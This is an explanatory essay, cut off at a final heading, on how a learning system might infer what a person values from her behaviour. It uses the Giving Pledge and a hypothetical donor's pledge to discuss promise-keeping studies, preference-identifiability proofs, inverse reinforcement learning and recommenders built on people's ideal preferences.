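Bill Gates, Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett launched the Giving Pledge in 2010, and 57 American individuals, couples or families signed that year. The Institute for Policy Studies, in its *New Report "Giving Pledge at 15" by the Charity Reform Initiative* (2025), found that only one living couple among them, Laura and John Arnold, had fulfilled the pledge. The Arnolds had given away an estimated $4.76 billion and had $2.93 billion left. The institute also looked at 22 signers who had died, 14 of them from the 2010 group. Eight of the 22 had given away at least half of their wealth, while alive or through their estates.

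The count of living signers is weak evidence that people are breaking their promise, because the pledge allows them to give at death. A living signer who has given nothing so far may plan to leave everything to charity or may have no intention of giving, and her record would be the same in either case.

Buffett's case shows how much of a pledge's outcome can remain undecided until the pledger dies. In *My Philanthropic Pledge*, Buffett (2010) promised that more than 99% of his wealth would go to philanthropy "during my lifetime or at death". Lake's *George Soros never signed the Giving Pledge* (2026) reported that he had given away more than $60 billion by July 2026, which Forbes put at 30% of his wealth. A learner that judged him on those figures would have concluded that he was far short of his target. IBTimes UK's *'Not Guilt, but Rather Gratitude'* (2026) reported his death on 2 December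 2026, at the age of 96. His three children are to distribute his remaining shares in his company, worth about $156.6 billion, to four charitable foundations.

Buffett had also changed his mind about who should receive the money. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After donating $48 billion to the Gates Foundation*, reported in July that he was directing his fortune to his family's charitable organisations instead. Anyone who saw only the Gates Foundation's accounts might have thought he was abandoning his pledge.

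The deadline has passed for most of the signers who have died, although some may have left money to a spouse who will give it away later. Eight out of 22 is a poor result. It is hard to say whether the other 14 never intended to give, kept postponing it or died before they had made the arrangements. Twenty-two people are also too few to predict what the remaining signers will do.

Lake reports that a spokesperson for the pledge called the institute's report "misleading" for excluding gifts to foundations. This objection doesn't seem to apply to the institute's count of fulfilled pledges, which included the Arnolds even though they gave mostly to their own foundation. The institute also included foundations when it estimated that the 2010 signers had given $206 billion, 80% of it to private foundations. It objects that foundations can hold money for years before passing it to working charities.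 A donor who controls her foundation also gives up less than one who gives the money to someone else, so the gift is weaker evidence of how much she cares about the recipients.

Rapid growth in signers' fortunes makes their progress even harder to judge. Of the original American signers, 32 are still billionaires, and their combined wealth has risen by 283%. A signer who had $2 billion in 2010 and immediately gave away half would have kept her promise at that moment. If the remaining billion had then grown by 283%, she would now have $3.83 billion, and her gift would be only 21% of her gift and present wealth combined. If she had instead given nothing while the whole $2 billion grew at that rate, she could meet the target today by giving half. Comparing past gifts with present wealth would make the second approach look better, although she would have given sooner under the first.

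People can also value giving without signing a pledge. Lake cites a Forbes estimate that the investor George Soros, who never signed, has given away 76% of his wealth. A learner that took a missing signature as evidence that someone didn't care about giving would be badly wrong about him.

### Why signers might withdraw

In *Peter Thiel is actively convincing billionaires to abandon The Giving Pledge*, Angelo (2026) reports that Thiel, an investor, said he had discouraged people from signing the pledge and "gently encouraged" some signers to withdraw. Thiel said most of the signers he had talked to had at least expressed regret. The organisers replied that they welcomed discussion about philanthropy and that many signers had already met their commitments. Fewer people are signing than in the pledge's early years, with four new signers in 2024 and 14 in 2025.

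Angelo names nobody who has withdrawn because of Thiel, so it isn't clear how much effect Thiel has had. New signatures have fallen, but that may be because the billionaires who most wanted to sign did so in the first few years.

If a signer withdraws now, the timing suggests an audience effect. Many people are still sick and poor, and the signer is probably richer than he was in 2010, so the charitable reasons for giving should be at least as strong. But the pledge has lost prestige among other rich people, so someone who signed mainly for that prestige would have less reason to stay.

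But the signer may have changed his beliefs instead. Thiel told Elon Musk that Musk's money would go to left-wing charities chosen by Gates. A signer who believed this and disliked those charities might withdraw because he cared where his money went. People who discuss the pledge with Thiel may also have had doubts before he raised the subject.

Suppose, as a rough illustration, that half of all signers joined mainly for the audience, and that 20% of them withdraw when the pledge becomes unfashionable. If only 5% of the other signers withdraw, a person who leaves has an 80% chance of having signed mainly for the audience. If arguments like Thiel's persuade 15% of the others to leave, that chance falls to 57%. This is barely above the starting estimate of 50%, so the timing of a withdrawal is then only weak evidence of why the person signed.

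The signer's later giving would be more revealing. He might take his name off the list because he no longer wants to be associated with it, but still give as much as before. In that case, his signature would have depended on the audience, but his giving would not.

Withdrawing can also be more honest than staying. Nobody enforces the pledge, so a signer who has lost interest can stay on the list and give nothing. A signer who instead asks the organisers to remove his name may not want to leave a promise standing that he no longer intends to keep.

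### Why a kept pledge is also ambiguous

If Mara gives the full $5,000 in her second year, she may have given the last $3,500 mainly because she had said she would. Many people want to keep their word even when they no longer care much about what they promised. So her keeping the pledge is not conclusive evidence that she values giving a tenth of her income.

Christoph Vanberg tested this motive in a laboratory in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?* (2008). Participants exchanged messages in pairs before they knew which of them would be the decider. The decider could keep 14 euros and leave her partner with nothing, or take 10 euros and give her partner a five-in-six chance of receiving 12. Many participants promised in their messages to make the generous choice.

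People might keep such a promise because they don't want to disappoint someone who is relying on it. To separate this motive from a wish to keep one's word, Vanberg gave half of the deciders a new partner after the messages had been exchanged. Each of these deciders could see what somebody else had told her new partner, but the new partner didn't know about the switch. A new partner who had received a promise would therefore still expect generosity, even though the decider hadn't made that promise.

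Deciders who had made a promise to their current partner were generous about three quarters of the time. When somebody else had made the promise, deciders were generous a little more than half the time, even though they believed their partners' expectations were about the same. The difference suggests that people care about keeping their own promises, not only about what others expect of them.

In this experiment, about a fifth of the deciders may have been generous only because they had given their word. The proportion could be very different for a giving pledge. Vanberg's participants made their promises to a particular person and kept or broke them within minutes, with small sums at stake. Mara promised to give for decades, and the people her money would help don't know about her promise.

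Giving What We Can has asked its signers what they would have given if they had never come across the organisation. From their answers, Whitfield estimated that about 33% of the money they donate is due to the organisation, and that they would have given the rest anyway. Among the largest donors, only about 14% was due to it. This fits the held-value reading quite well, because most of the money seems to come from people who were already willing to give it.

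The estimate doesn't directly measure promise-keeping, since the organisation also recommends charities and makes it easier to donate. People may also be poor judges of what they would have done, and Whitfield had to make assumptions about those who didn't answer. Even so, the 33% is consistent with some signers giving partly because they promised, and with some coming to care more after they joined.

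It also matters how much someone must sacrifice to keep a pledge. Buffett wrote that he and his family would give up nothing they needed or wanted by giving away 99% of his wealth. Mara would probably notice the loss of $5,000 from a salary of $50,000. Keeping her pledge would therefore show a stronger motive, but that motive could be either concern for the recipients or a wish to keep her word.

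These motives would lead her to act differently outside the terms of the pledge. If she gave mainly to keep her word, she would probably stop at 10% and might be relieved if the organisation closed and released her. If she cared mainly about the people her money helps, she might give extra after a disaster and would probably keep giving without the pledge. A budgeting assistant that had seen her give $5,000 could reasonably set aside the same amount next year, but it would have little reason to think she wanted to give $6,000.

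## Can a learner tell the readings apart from data?

A few years of Mara's bank records give a budgeting assistant little evidence about which reading of her pledge is right. More data would help, but there is a proof that no amount of it is enough unless the assistant's designers also assume something about how people turn their goals into actions.

### One record, many explanations

The proof comes from Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They divide any explanation of behaviour into a reward function and a planner. The reward function scores outcomes by how much the person wants them. The planner turns those wants into actions, and it includes all the person's biases and mistakes. A learner sees only the actions and has to infer both the reward function and the planner from them.

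Mara publicly pledged $5,000 and gave $1,500. Perhaps she values giving but plans badly and keeps putting off the transfer. Or perhaps she plans well and values being seen to give, so she signed where her colleagues could see her and then gave about as much as she wanted to. Both explanations predict the same signature and the same twelve payments of $125, so a learner can't tell from her record alone which is right.

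Armstrong and Mindermann show that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. Their proof uses a planner that ignores what the person wants and always produces the observed behaviour. A learner that is free to assume any planner could therefore attribute any desire to Mara.

When several explanations fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measured an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it, and found that some of the simplest explanations are absurd. One is that Mara wanted nothing and just behaved as she did. Another is that she wanted to do exactly what she did each month and planned it perfectly. A third is that she wanted the opposite and always picked the worst option for herself. Each needs little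 more than a description of her behaviour. A sensible explanation needs a longer program because it has to specify how strong each of her biases is and when it operates.

A learner also can't use simplicity to tell a sensible explanation from its opposite. "Mara wants to help strangers and is fairly good at it" is about as simple as "Mara wants strangers to suffer and makes plans that reliably defeat her own aims".

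This part of the argument is less secure than the one-line proof. It assumes a reasonable programming language, since someone could design one in which the sensible explanation is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue only informally that sensible explanations must be long. They point out that people in different cultures explain the same behaviour differently, and that one person may change her mind about whether a choice was rational. Their conclusion is plausible, because nobody has found a short rule for telling a bias from a preference.

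A pledge doesn't solve the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann suppose that the learner already knows what the person would do in every situation. For Mara, that would include every form she would sign and every answer she would give in an interview. Her pledge is more behaviour, and any goal can be paired with some planner that would produce the pledge. To count it as evidence that she values giving, the learner has to assume something like "people usually pledge to do things they care about".

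Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative and argue that observation alone can't supply them. People rely on them all the time. A friend who says that Mara means well but is hopeless with money is using shared ideas about what people usually want and what mistakes they usually make. Once a learner has some assumptions like these, it can learn a great deal from data.

### What researchers have proved since

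According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, economists found a related problem in the 1990s: behaviour alone doesn't determine a person's rewards, beliefs and patience. If analysts can treat one of these as known, the others are easier to estimate. For example, a player serving in a match obviously wants to win, so her choices reveal something about what she believes. Analysts can't assume Mara's goal in the same way.

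Knowing exactly how a person is biased often isn't enough for a learner to solve the problem. Skalse and Abate (2024) proved this in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*. They studied hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward t steps away counts for 1/(1 + t) of its value. Like present bias, it makes people abandon their plans. In almost any setting, a learner that knows this formula and has unlimited observations of the person in that setting still can't work out what she would do if she weighed the future consistently.

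They describe someone who can buy a gym membership and, once she has it, can exercise or go home. It is easy to invent a second person who makes the same choices for different reasons:

| | Skalse and Abate's gym member | A second, invented member |
|---|---|---|
| Buying the membership | −1 | +1 |
| Exercising | −16 | −1 |
| Later benefit of exercise | +30 | 0 |

When the first member considers buying, exercise is one step away and its benefit is two steps away, so the plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 to her, and she buys the membership. At the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she goes home. The second member gains 1 from the membership because she likes having it. Exercising is worth −1 to her and has no later benefit, so she goes home too.

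Allowing for noisy choices doesn't help a learner tell the two members apart, because the chance of each choice depends only on the difference in value between the options. That difference is 1 at the desk and −1 in the gym for both members. But if they gave the future its full weight, the first would exercise and the second still wouldn't. The first resembles Mara on the held-value reading. The second likes being a member the way someone might like being known as a donor.

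A different setting would separate them. If the gym sold a membership card that didn't open the door, only the second member would have a reason to buy it. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a longer paper by the same researchers, cites work showing that information from several settings can reduce this kind of ambiguity. It also cites experiments in which a wrong model of someone's biases led to large errors about her goals, and a more accurate model led to smaller ones. So a better model of bias can help a learner even if it is never perfect.

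People may also misjudge the results of their own actions. Suppose 80% of Mara's gifts do some good, but she notices only half of the successes. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that her choices would follow exactly the same pattern as those of someone who judges results accurately in a world where 40% of gifts do good. A learner that saw only the choices could not tell which person it was observing.

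They also show that intervening can help when the bias is confirmation bias, in which a person discounts bad news about an option she already favours. If a system deliberately made that option fail many times in a row, an unbiased person would abandon it and a biased one would keep choosing it. The test wouldn't work for someone who overlooks successes, because it produces none. A budgeting assistant shouldn't sabotage Mara's gifts to see how she reacts, but it could try gentler changes to her circumstances, which may be more informative than watching her for another year.

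### A pledge as a noisy choice

To learn from a pledge, a system needs to know how likely Mara would have been to sign it under each reading. The standard method comes from *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020), which treats any behaviour as a noisy choice among options, even if nobody listed them. If a woman switches off a robot when she could have left it running, the robot can infer that whatever it was about to do was worse than stopping.

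Besides the noisy-choice rule, the method requires the set of options and what Jeon and colleagues call a grounding function, which translates each option into outcomes the person might care about. In this model, a signature has value only through what it leads to.

When a learner interprets a pledge, both the options the person considered and the grounding are uncertain. Mara may have chosen only between signing and declining, or she may also have considered a private resolution or an automatic transfer. Jeon and colleagues warn that a learner may infer the wrong rewards if it guesses the options wrongly. The grounding is uncertain because each reading links the signature to a different outcome.

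If signing and declining were the only options, the probability that she signs is

P(sign) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (B − c)))

Here c is what it costs her to be bound by the pledge, β is how reliably she picks what she values, and B is the benefit she expects from signing:

| Reading | Benefit of signing (B) |
|---|---|
| Held value | The extra giving she expects the pledge to produce × how much she values it |
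| Audience | The change in what people believe about her × how much she values that belief |
| Aspiration | The progress she expects towards caring more × how much she wants to make it |

On the error reading, she signs with some fixed probability, such as 10%, whatever her values are.

Suppose, for illustration, that β is 1, c is 2.2, and B is 3.6 on the held-value reading and 2.6 on the aspiration reading. She then signs with a probability of 80% on the first reading and 60% on the second. On the audience reading, B depends on who will know. If a public signature is worth 4 to her, she signs with a probability of 86%, but if nobody will find out, B is zero and the probability falls to 10%. A public signature would therefore do little to distinguish the three readings, but a private one would be strong evidence against the audience reading.

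Researchers had already used similar methods to infer people's goals and biases together. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes a program that considers many possible people, who differ in their tastes, their beliefs, how steeply they discount the future and whether they foresee their own changes of mind. In one example, someone goes to a doughnut shop twice and a vegetarian café once. A learner that ignores temptation infers that she prefers doughnuts. The program gives a 59% probability that she prefers the café, because temptation could explain the doughnuts.

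In another example, a person takes a roundabout route to the café, apparently to avoid passing the doughnut shop. Her detour resembles a pledge because she accepts a longer walk to protect a plan. But she might have been heading for a noodle shop without knowing it was closed, and the program does not rule out either explanation.

Evans and colleagues also asked 120 people to rate explanations of similar journeys, after showing them earlier trips on which the person had favoured the café. The participants gave the highest ratings to explanations about giving in to temptation or avoiding it. They seem to share the program's assumptions, which gives those assumptions some support. However, the program could reach its conclusions only because its designers had limited the possible explanations, leaving out the possibility that a diner wanted to be seen eating vegetables.

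### Updating on two observations

Suppose a learner starts with a probability of 0.3 for the held-value reading, 0.4 for the audience reading and 0.3 for the aspiration reading. Mara renews her pledge in private and later joins a course on giving. All the numbers are invented, including the probability of each action under each reading.

| | Held value | Audience | Aspiration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
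| Chance that she renews in private | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Probability after she renews | 0.52 | 0.09 | 0.39 |
| Chance that she joins the course | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Probability after she joins | 0.27 | 0.02 | 0.71 |

The learner multiplies each reading's starting probability by the chance of what Mara did under that reading, which gives 0.24, 0.04 and 0.18. It divides each result by their sum, 0.46, so that they total 1, and then repeats the process for the course. The private renewal nearly eliminates the audience reading, and the course moves most of the remaining probability from held value to aspiration.

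The calculation assumes that the two actions are independent once the reading is known. For example, if Mara already holds the value, renewing shouldn't make her any more or less likely to join the course. That assumption would be false if the renewal form had a pre-ticked box for the course. Suppose half of the people who renew leave the box ticked without noticing, whatever their motives. The chances of joining would then be 0.6 for held value, 0.55 for audience and 0.85 for aspiration, and the learner would end up giving the three readings probabilities of 0.45, 0.07 and 0.48.

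The result also depends on the invented probabilities. Someone who already cares about strangers might well take a course to learn which charities do the most good. If her chance of taking one were 0.5 instead of 0.2, the held-value reading would end with a probability of 0.48 and the aspiration reading with 0.50. Data from many other people could improve the estimate, but only if somebody had already worked out which of them held the value and which were aspiring to it.

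A private renewal is also weaker evidence against the audience reading if Mara's audience is herself. If half of the people who fit that reading are self-signallers, who would renew in private with a probability of 0.8, the overall probability of a private renewal under that reading is 0.45. Observing one then lowers the reading's probability only from 0.40 to 0.30.

The example leaves out the error reading and assumes that only one of the others is true of Mara, although more than one may be. A more realistic learner would need more observations, because it would have to estimate how much each motive contributes.

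### Which observations are most useful?

A good test changes something that matters more on one reading than on the others. These five seem the most promising:

| Change | Held value | Audience | Aspiration | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody will know whether she renews | Renews | Lets the pledge lapse | Usually renews | Lets the pledge lapse |
| Giving becomes more expensive | Gives less but keeps trying | Continues while the credit is worth the price | May pause, because her own motive is still weak | Stops |
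| She can leave quietly and easily | Stays | Leaves | Stays, or asks for a trial period | Leaves |
| She can have an automatic transfer or meetings with experienced donors | Takes the transfer | Takes whichever others will notice | Takes the meetings | Takes neither |
| Several years pass | Gives a steady share, or more if obstacles disappear | Gives more or less as her audience changes | Gives a growing share and needs fewer incentives, or gives up | Stops early |

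Removing the audience is probably the best single test, as long as Mara believes nobody will find out what she does. When a learner can't arrange this, it could compare how she behaves with different people. *Value Faces* (2026) describes a system that uses language models to help people see how they have presented themselves across their relationships and over time. If Mara mentioned malaria constantly to her colleagues and never to her sister, that would be modest evidence for the audience reading, though her colleagues might just be more interested in malaria.

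Raising the cost is a weaker test because all three readings predict fewer public signatures. If c rises from 2.2 to 3.2 in the signing formula, the probability of a public signature falls from 80% to 60% on the held-value reading, from 86% to 69% on the audience reading and from 60% to 35% on the aspiration reading. The learner might also mistake a shortage of money for a lack of concern.

An easy exit helps identify people who give only because they promised, as some of the deciders in Vanberg's experiment may have done. But Mara may also stay because she never gets round to leaving, like employees who keep a default savings plan. Asking her to choose between staying and leaving, with neither option preselected, would be better.

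Offers of help can separate held value from aspiration better than the other tests do. Someone who already cares but puts off the transfer needs the automatic payment. An aspirant may want it too, but it wouldn't help her understand why strangers' needs matter. A refusal is harder to interpret, because someone may underestimate her own bias, as the savers in John's experiment apparently did, and turn down help she needs.

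Watching someone over time is the only test that needs no intervention, and some of its limits are known. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* considers a person who gradually finds out which option suits her best. If the preference learner knows only that her mistakes become rarer, it can find her best option by copying her most recent choice, but it can't work out how strongly she prefers it. If her choices also follow the noisy-choice rule, and her beliefs about her own tastes become accurate quickly enough, it can estimate the strength of her preferences from how often she chooses each option.

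Both results assume a fixed preference, which Mara may not have if she is aspiring. Her latest gifts would still be better evidence of where her preference was heading than her first ones. But a learner that expected her preference to stop changing could mistake a pause for her final preference.

### Where the readings still coincide

Some people would pass every test for a held value without caring much about the recipients. Someone who wants to deserve praise, in Adam Smith's sense, has to give even when nobody is looking, so she would accept the automatic transfer and refuse the chance to quit quietly. Her donations probably wouldn't reveal that she thinks mostly about her own character, though conversation might.

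An aspiration also becomes a held value if the person succeeds. By her tenth year, Mara might give for the same reasons as someone who had cared all along, and only her early record would show the difference. If she fails, she may stop after a few months, much like someone who signed by mistake.

Armstrong and Mindermann's result still applies after all five tests. A sceptic could say that Mara renewed in private because she expected word to get out, and took the meetings because she hoped to impress the donors. Each addition makes the story less believable, but the learner can reject it only by assuming that people rarely plan so elaborately for an audience. Most people would accept that assumption, and designers should state it openly. An assistant has little reason, though, to choose between two readings that predict the same response to every offer it could make.

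### When people know that a system is learning from them

The tests also assume that Mara doesn't change her behaviour because a system is observing it. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, tested a similar assumption with 750 people using a custom music player. Each participant read one of three descriptions of how the recommendation algorithm learned people's tastes. Those who read that it mainly used "likes" and "dislikes" pressed these buttons 1.9 times as often as those who read that it mainly used listening time.

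Participants who expected recommendations also behaved differently from those who didn't, which suggests that many were trying to influence what they would hear. In a survey afterwards, nearly half said they did this on real platforms. Some ignored things they liked so the platform wouldn't show them too many similar ones.

Pressing a button takes almost no effort, so the effect on pledges could be smaller. But Mara would have more reason to think about what she was telling the system if it controlled part of her salary. She might pledge 10% so that her assistant would move the money before she could spend it. The pledge would then work as an instruction and be good evidence that she wanted to give and expected to have trouble doing it. Or she might care about giving but avoid pledging because she didn't want the reminders, and a learner would be wrong to take her silence as indifference.

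The assistant can also become an audience. If Mara knows it records her private renewals, she may renew partly so that it classifies her as generous, especially if she thinks her employer or bank can see the classification. This would weaken the most useful of the five tests.

### Can current systems find the value behind a choice?

Language models learn many assumptions about people in training, so they might supply the ones that Armstrong and Mindermann show are necessary. Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Value Benchmark*, tested which assumptions models make by default. In their example, a patient always chooses doctors who take time to explain treatments, and all of them happen to be family doctors. An assistant might infer that she values having a say in her treatment, or merely that she likes family doctors. To find out which, one could offer her a choice between a specialist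 who explains things well and a family doctor who doesn't.

The benchmark does this with hundreds of combinations. A model first sees up to 40 choices in which a value, such as avoiding harm, always appears with a superficial feature, such as formal language. It then predicts a choice in which the two conflict. Across nine models from Google, OpenAI and Meta, the predictions followed the value only 30% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Larger models did slightly worse on average than smaller ones. Telling the models to follow the underlying value raised the figure to 33%, and asking them to reason step by step lowered it to 25%.

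These models all date from April 2025 or earlier, so the 30% may not apply to today's much more capable ones. The design also leaves no uniquely correct answer, because the earlier choices fit both explanations equally well. Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that predicting the value isn't always reasonable. The benchmark therefore measures which explanation a model assumes when the data fit both. Forty examples helped no more than a handful because every extra example had the same ambiguity.

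They also found that models matched choices to values accurately when told which values the options represented. The main difficulty seems to have been recognising a value that nobody had named. A pledge often names one, so it could help a model with this, but the model would still have to work out whether Mara held the value, wanted credit for it or was trying to acquire it.

Other recent methods look for motives in longer records. *Behavior Latticing* tries to infer each user's own motivations from everyday activity, so that designers don't have to choose the same goals for everyone. For *Behavior2Value*, Hou, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 5,440 purchases from the Chinese shopping site Taobao and the searches, clicks and comparisons that led to each one. They point out that an expensive purchase doesn't prove that a shopper is indifferent to price, and reading reviews doesn't prove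 that she dislikes risk.

Their model considers one value at a time and assesses whether the shopper's behaviour provides enough evidence for it. It identified the full set of values behind a purchase about 34% better than strong general-purpose models. The dataset has a "none" label for purchases with too little evidence. A learner that interprets pledges would need something similar, since it will often lack good grounds for choosing a reading.

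But psychologists, not the shoppers, decided which values were correct in the final test. A high score therefore shows that the model's answers match the psychologists' judgments, which could be wrong about why a particular person bought a particular kettle. The psychologists also left "exploratory interest" out of the standard labels because they couldn't identify it reliably from a single purchase. That label seems closest to aspiration, and a single pledge may be just as hard to classify.

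## Are people better off when a system serves what they wish they wanted?

A learner that can't tell why Mara pledged could ask what she wishes she wanted and act on her answer. Ekstrand and Willemsen (2016), in *Behaviorism is Not Enough*, argued that recommender systems should do something similar. They saw two possible explanations for why users say one thing and do another. Some users may misunderstand their own desires, so a system serves them best by following their behaviour. Others may be unhappy with their behaviour and want to change it, and a system that learns from their past behaviour will only reinforce it. Ekstrand and Willemsen hoped that recommenders could support people's "better selves", but they didn't test whether this would leave anyone better off.

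### Recommending what people ideally want to read

*Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues, 2023) reports such a test with news articles. The researchers first showed 898 people 52 social media posts about articles. Participants said whether they were inclined to read each article now or save it for later, and rated on a 100-point scale how much they "ACTUALLY" wanted to read it and how much they would "IDEALLY" want to. The second rating is an ideal preference, which may differ from what a person feels drawn to. The researchers then trained models to predict both ratings for ten of the articles from a person's reactions to the other 42.

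Next, 6,488 new people reacted to the 42 articles, and each received a recommendation from the remaining ten. One group got the article that the models predicted they would most actually want to read, another got the one they were predicted to most ideally want to read, and a third got a random article. Participants could choose the recommended article or a random one. Whatever they chose, they all read and rated the recommended article, so that the ratings wouldn't come only from people who already found it appealing.

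Both kinds of personal recommendation beat the random ones on every measure. The main comparison covers the 2,504 people for whom the two models picked different articles. For example, the "ideal" model was more likely to recommend personal finance tips, and the "actual" model a story about a paternity scandal.

| Outcome (out of 7, except the first) | Actual preference | Ideal preference |
|---|---|---|
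| Chose the recommended article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Expected the recommendation to make them better off | 3.37 | 4.06 |
| Felt better off after reading | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt their time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Likely to use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

People who received ideal-preference recommendations also said they would pay about 19% more per month for the service. Khambatta and colleagues had registered 11 predictions in advance, and ten held. The exception was that people given the more enjoyable articles were not clearly more likely to say they would read similar ones in future.

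### What the ratings can show

The "actual" preferences in this experiment were also survey answers, so the experiment compared two things people said about themselves. Their reading choices suggest that the "actual" answers were closer to their behavior.

Reading the article seems to have made almost no difference to how much better off people felt. The gap between the two groups was 0.69 points before they read anything and 0.71 afterwards. People may have predicted the benefit accurately, or they may have judged the article both times by the kind of person who would read it. Someone who thinks sensible people read about pensions may feel better off after reading about them, even if she remembers none of it. That would be the self-image motive from the audience reading. Nobody checked whether the readers of finance tips went on to save more.

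The advantage might also shrink if people were free to ignore what they were shown. Suppose that only those who chose the recommended article had read it, that their ratings matched the group average, and that everyone else gained nothing. Measured in points above the bottom of the scale, the average benefit would be 0.40 × 2.91, or 1.16, for ideal recommendations and 0.52 × 2.20, or 1.14, for actual ones. The calculation is crude, but it shows how much the advantage could depend on whether people follow the recommendations.

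The experiment provides even less evidence about aspirations. Callard's music student would expect to enjoy symphonies less than films at first, so the lower enjoyment is consistent with an aspiration. It is equally consistent with the reader finding personal finance dull and never coming to like it. To tell which is true, researchers would have to follow people for months and see whether they came to enjoy the articles more.

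### How a pledge differs from a survey answer

Participants gave up nothing by saying what they would ideally read. They could have rated all 52 articles at 100, because wanting to read one didn't leave them less time for another. If a survey asked Mara what she would ideally give, she might say 20% of her income and mean it. When she pledged 10%, she committed to giving it, knowing that she couldn't also spend the money on a holiday. She also signed on her own initiative, whereas the participants rated articles that researchers gave them.

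In those respects, her pledge is better evidence of what she values than an ideal rating. But she signed it in front of colleagues, so the wish to look good may have influenced the pledge more than it influenced answers to a questionnaire. A reader who follows a recommendation they don't enjoy also loses only a few minutes, while Mara would lose another $3,500 by acting on her pledge. The finding that people felt better off after one worthy article gives little reason to expect her to feel the same about the money.

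### An impulsive self and a reflective self

A year before this experiment, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan had explained in theory why giving people more of what they choose can make them worse off (*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, 2022). They compare a platform to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of crisps and refills it. The guest may have hoped the host would take the bowl away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been right.

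In their model, a user with an impulsive self and a reflective self watches a series of videos. The reflective self gets an average value v from each video until it has had enough, and each video takes up time that would be worth W elsewhere. After each video, the reflective self still wants more with probability q. With probability p, the video appeals to the impulsive self, and the user automatically watches the next one. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to leave.

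On average, the reflective self wants 1/(1 − q) videos, and the user then watches another p/(1 − p) that it doesn't want. The net benefit of a visit to the reflective self is therefore

(v − W) / (1 − q) − W × p / (1 − p)

Suppose that v is 2 and W is 1:

| Type of platform | q | p | Videos wanted | Videos watched | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No impulsive appeal | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
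| Some impulsive appeal | 0.8 | 0.5 | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| Strong impulsive appeal | 0.8 | 0.8 | 5 | 9 | 1 |
| Very strong impulsive appeal | 0.8 | 0.9 | 5 | 14, if she visits | −4 |
| More lasting interest, some impulsive appeal | 0.875 | 0.5 | 8 | 9 | 7 |

Users watch nine videos on each platform, but they benefit seven times as much from the one with more lasting interest as from the one with strong impulsive appeal. A company that measured only viewing couldn't tell which platform it was running. If it kept increasing the impulsive appeal, viewing would rise for a while and then stop abruptly, because the reflective self can foresee a loss and decide not to open the app. Kleinberg and colleagues use this to explain why heavy users sometimes quit "cold turkey". In the model, all this can happen even though the company wants its users to be happy, because it wrongly assumes that they want whatever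 they watch.

Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge treating the reflective self's preferences as the user's actual ones, which is the assumption in dispute when someone breaks a pledge. The impulsive self presumably enjoys the four unwanted videos on the platform with strong impulsive appeal, but the model includes only the time they take. If we valued that enjoyment at 1.5 per video, the visit would be worth 7 instead of 1. Khambatta and colleagues' conclusion depends on a similar choice, since one set of articles did better on enjoyment and the other on feeling better off.

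The model fits Mara well if she already holds the value she pledged, because her reflective self signs the pledge and her impulsive self spends the money. If she made the pledge for an audience, her reflective self may be the one that cares about impressing her colleagues. If the pledge is an aspiration, neither self has the value yet, and the model doesn't include a way for her to acquire it.

Some evidence suggests that people's own plans affect how they later judge their behaviour. *Before You Scroll Again* (2026) studied which social media sessions people regretted. The gap between intended and actual use explained regret about twice as strongly as session length did. People also regretted sessions more when these took time from sleep or work. But regret is itself a reflective judgement, so this evidence can't settle whether reflective judgements should take priority.

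### Systems that follow people's own goals

People did not set their own goals in either of these earlier studies. Language models have since made this much easier, because users can describe what they want in ordinary words. In *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?*, Trattner (2026) reports that Facebook introduced controls of this kind in October 2026. Facebook combines users' instructions with its existing signals, and Trattner asks what happens when an instruction conflicts with what the user does next.

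The largest test so far comes from Threads, another of Meta's social networks, where people can type requests such as "more NBA news" or "less politics". In *Dear Algo*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared how often people used the app in the weeks before and after their first request. Usage rose by 6.4% among people who posted a request publicly, 4.2% among those who reposted someone else's and 8.6% among those who made one privately. More than 43,000 people made private requests, which at least can't have been meant to impress other users.

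There was no control group, though, and people may make requests when they are already becoming keener on the app. Even if the requests did cause the increase, Kleinberg's model shows why people can use an app more without being better off. Wang and colleagues say a randomised test of whether the system gives people what they asked for is still to come.

*Compass* (Barua, Wang and Zhang, 2026) came closer to measuring the benefit to users, but with only 15 people. Participants watched YouTube Shorts for up to five half-hour sessions over ten days, using a browser extension where they listed what they wanted to see more of or avoid. For eight of them, the extension also suggested changes to the list as they watched and kept adjusting the feed to match it. The other seven had to remember to open a separate page and do this themselves.

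Videos that matched people's requests made up 49% of the feed and 59% of viewing time in the first group, and 20% and 21% in the second. What both groups watched largely reflected what they were shown. A learner that had only the second group's viewing records might have concluded that these people cared little about the topics they had asked for. That would be a mistake, like inferring that people want to save because they were enrolled in a pension by default.

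The first group felt more in control of their feeds. They also gave higher ratings for scrolling with a purpose and for time well spent, but with so few people those differences could easily be due to chance. Barua and colleagues call their results suggestive. Most requests were for topics, such as the history of the Beatles, and few participants set goals about compulsive viewing, so the study tested something closer to subscribing to topics than to making a pledge.

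### What people leave out of their goals

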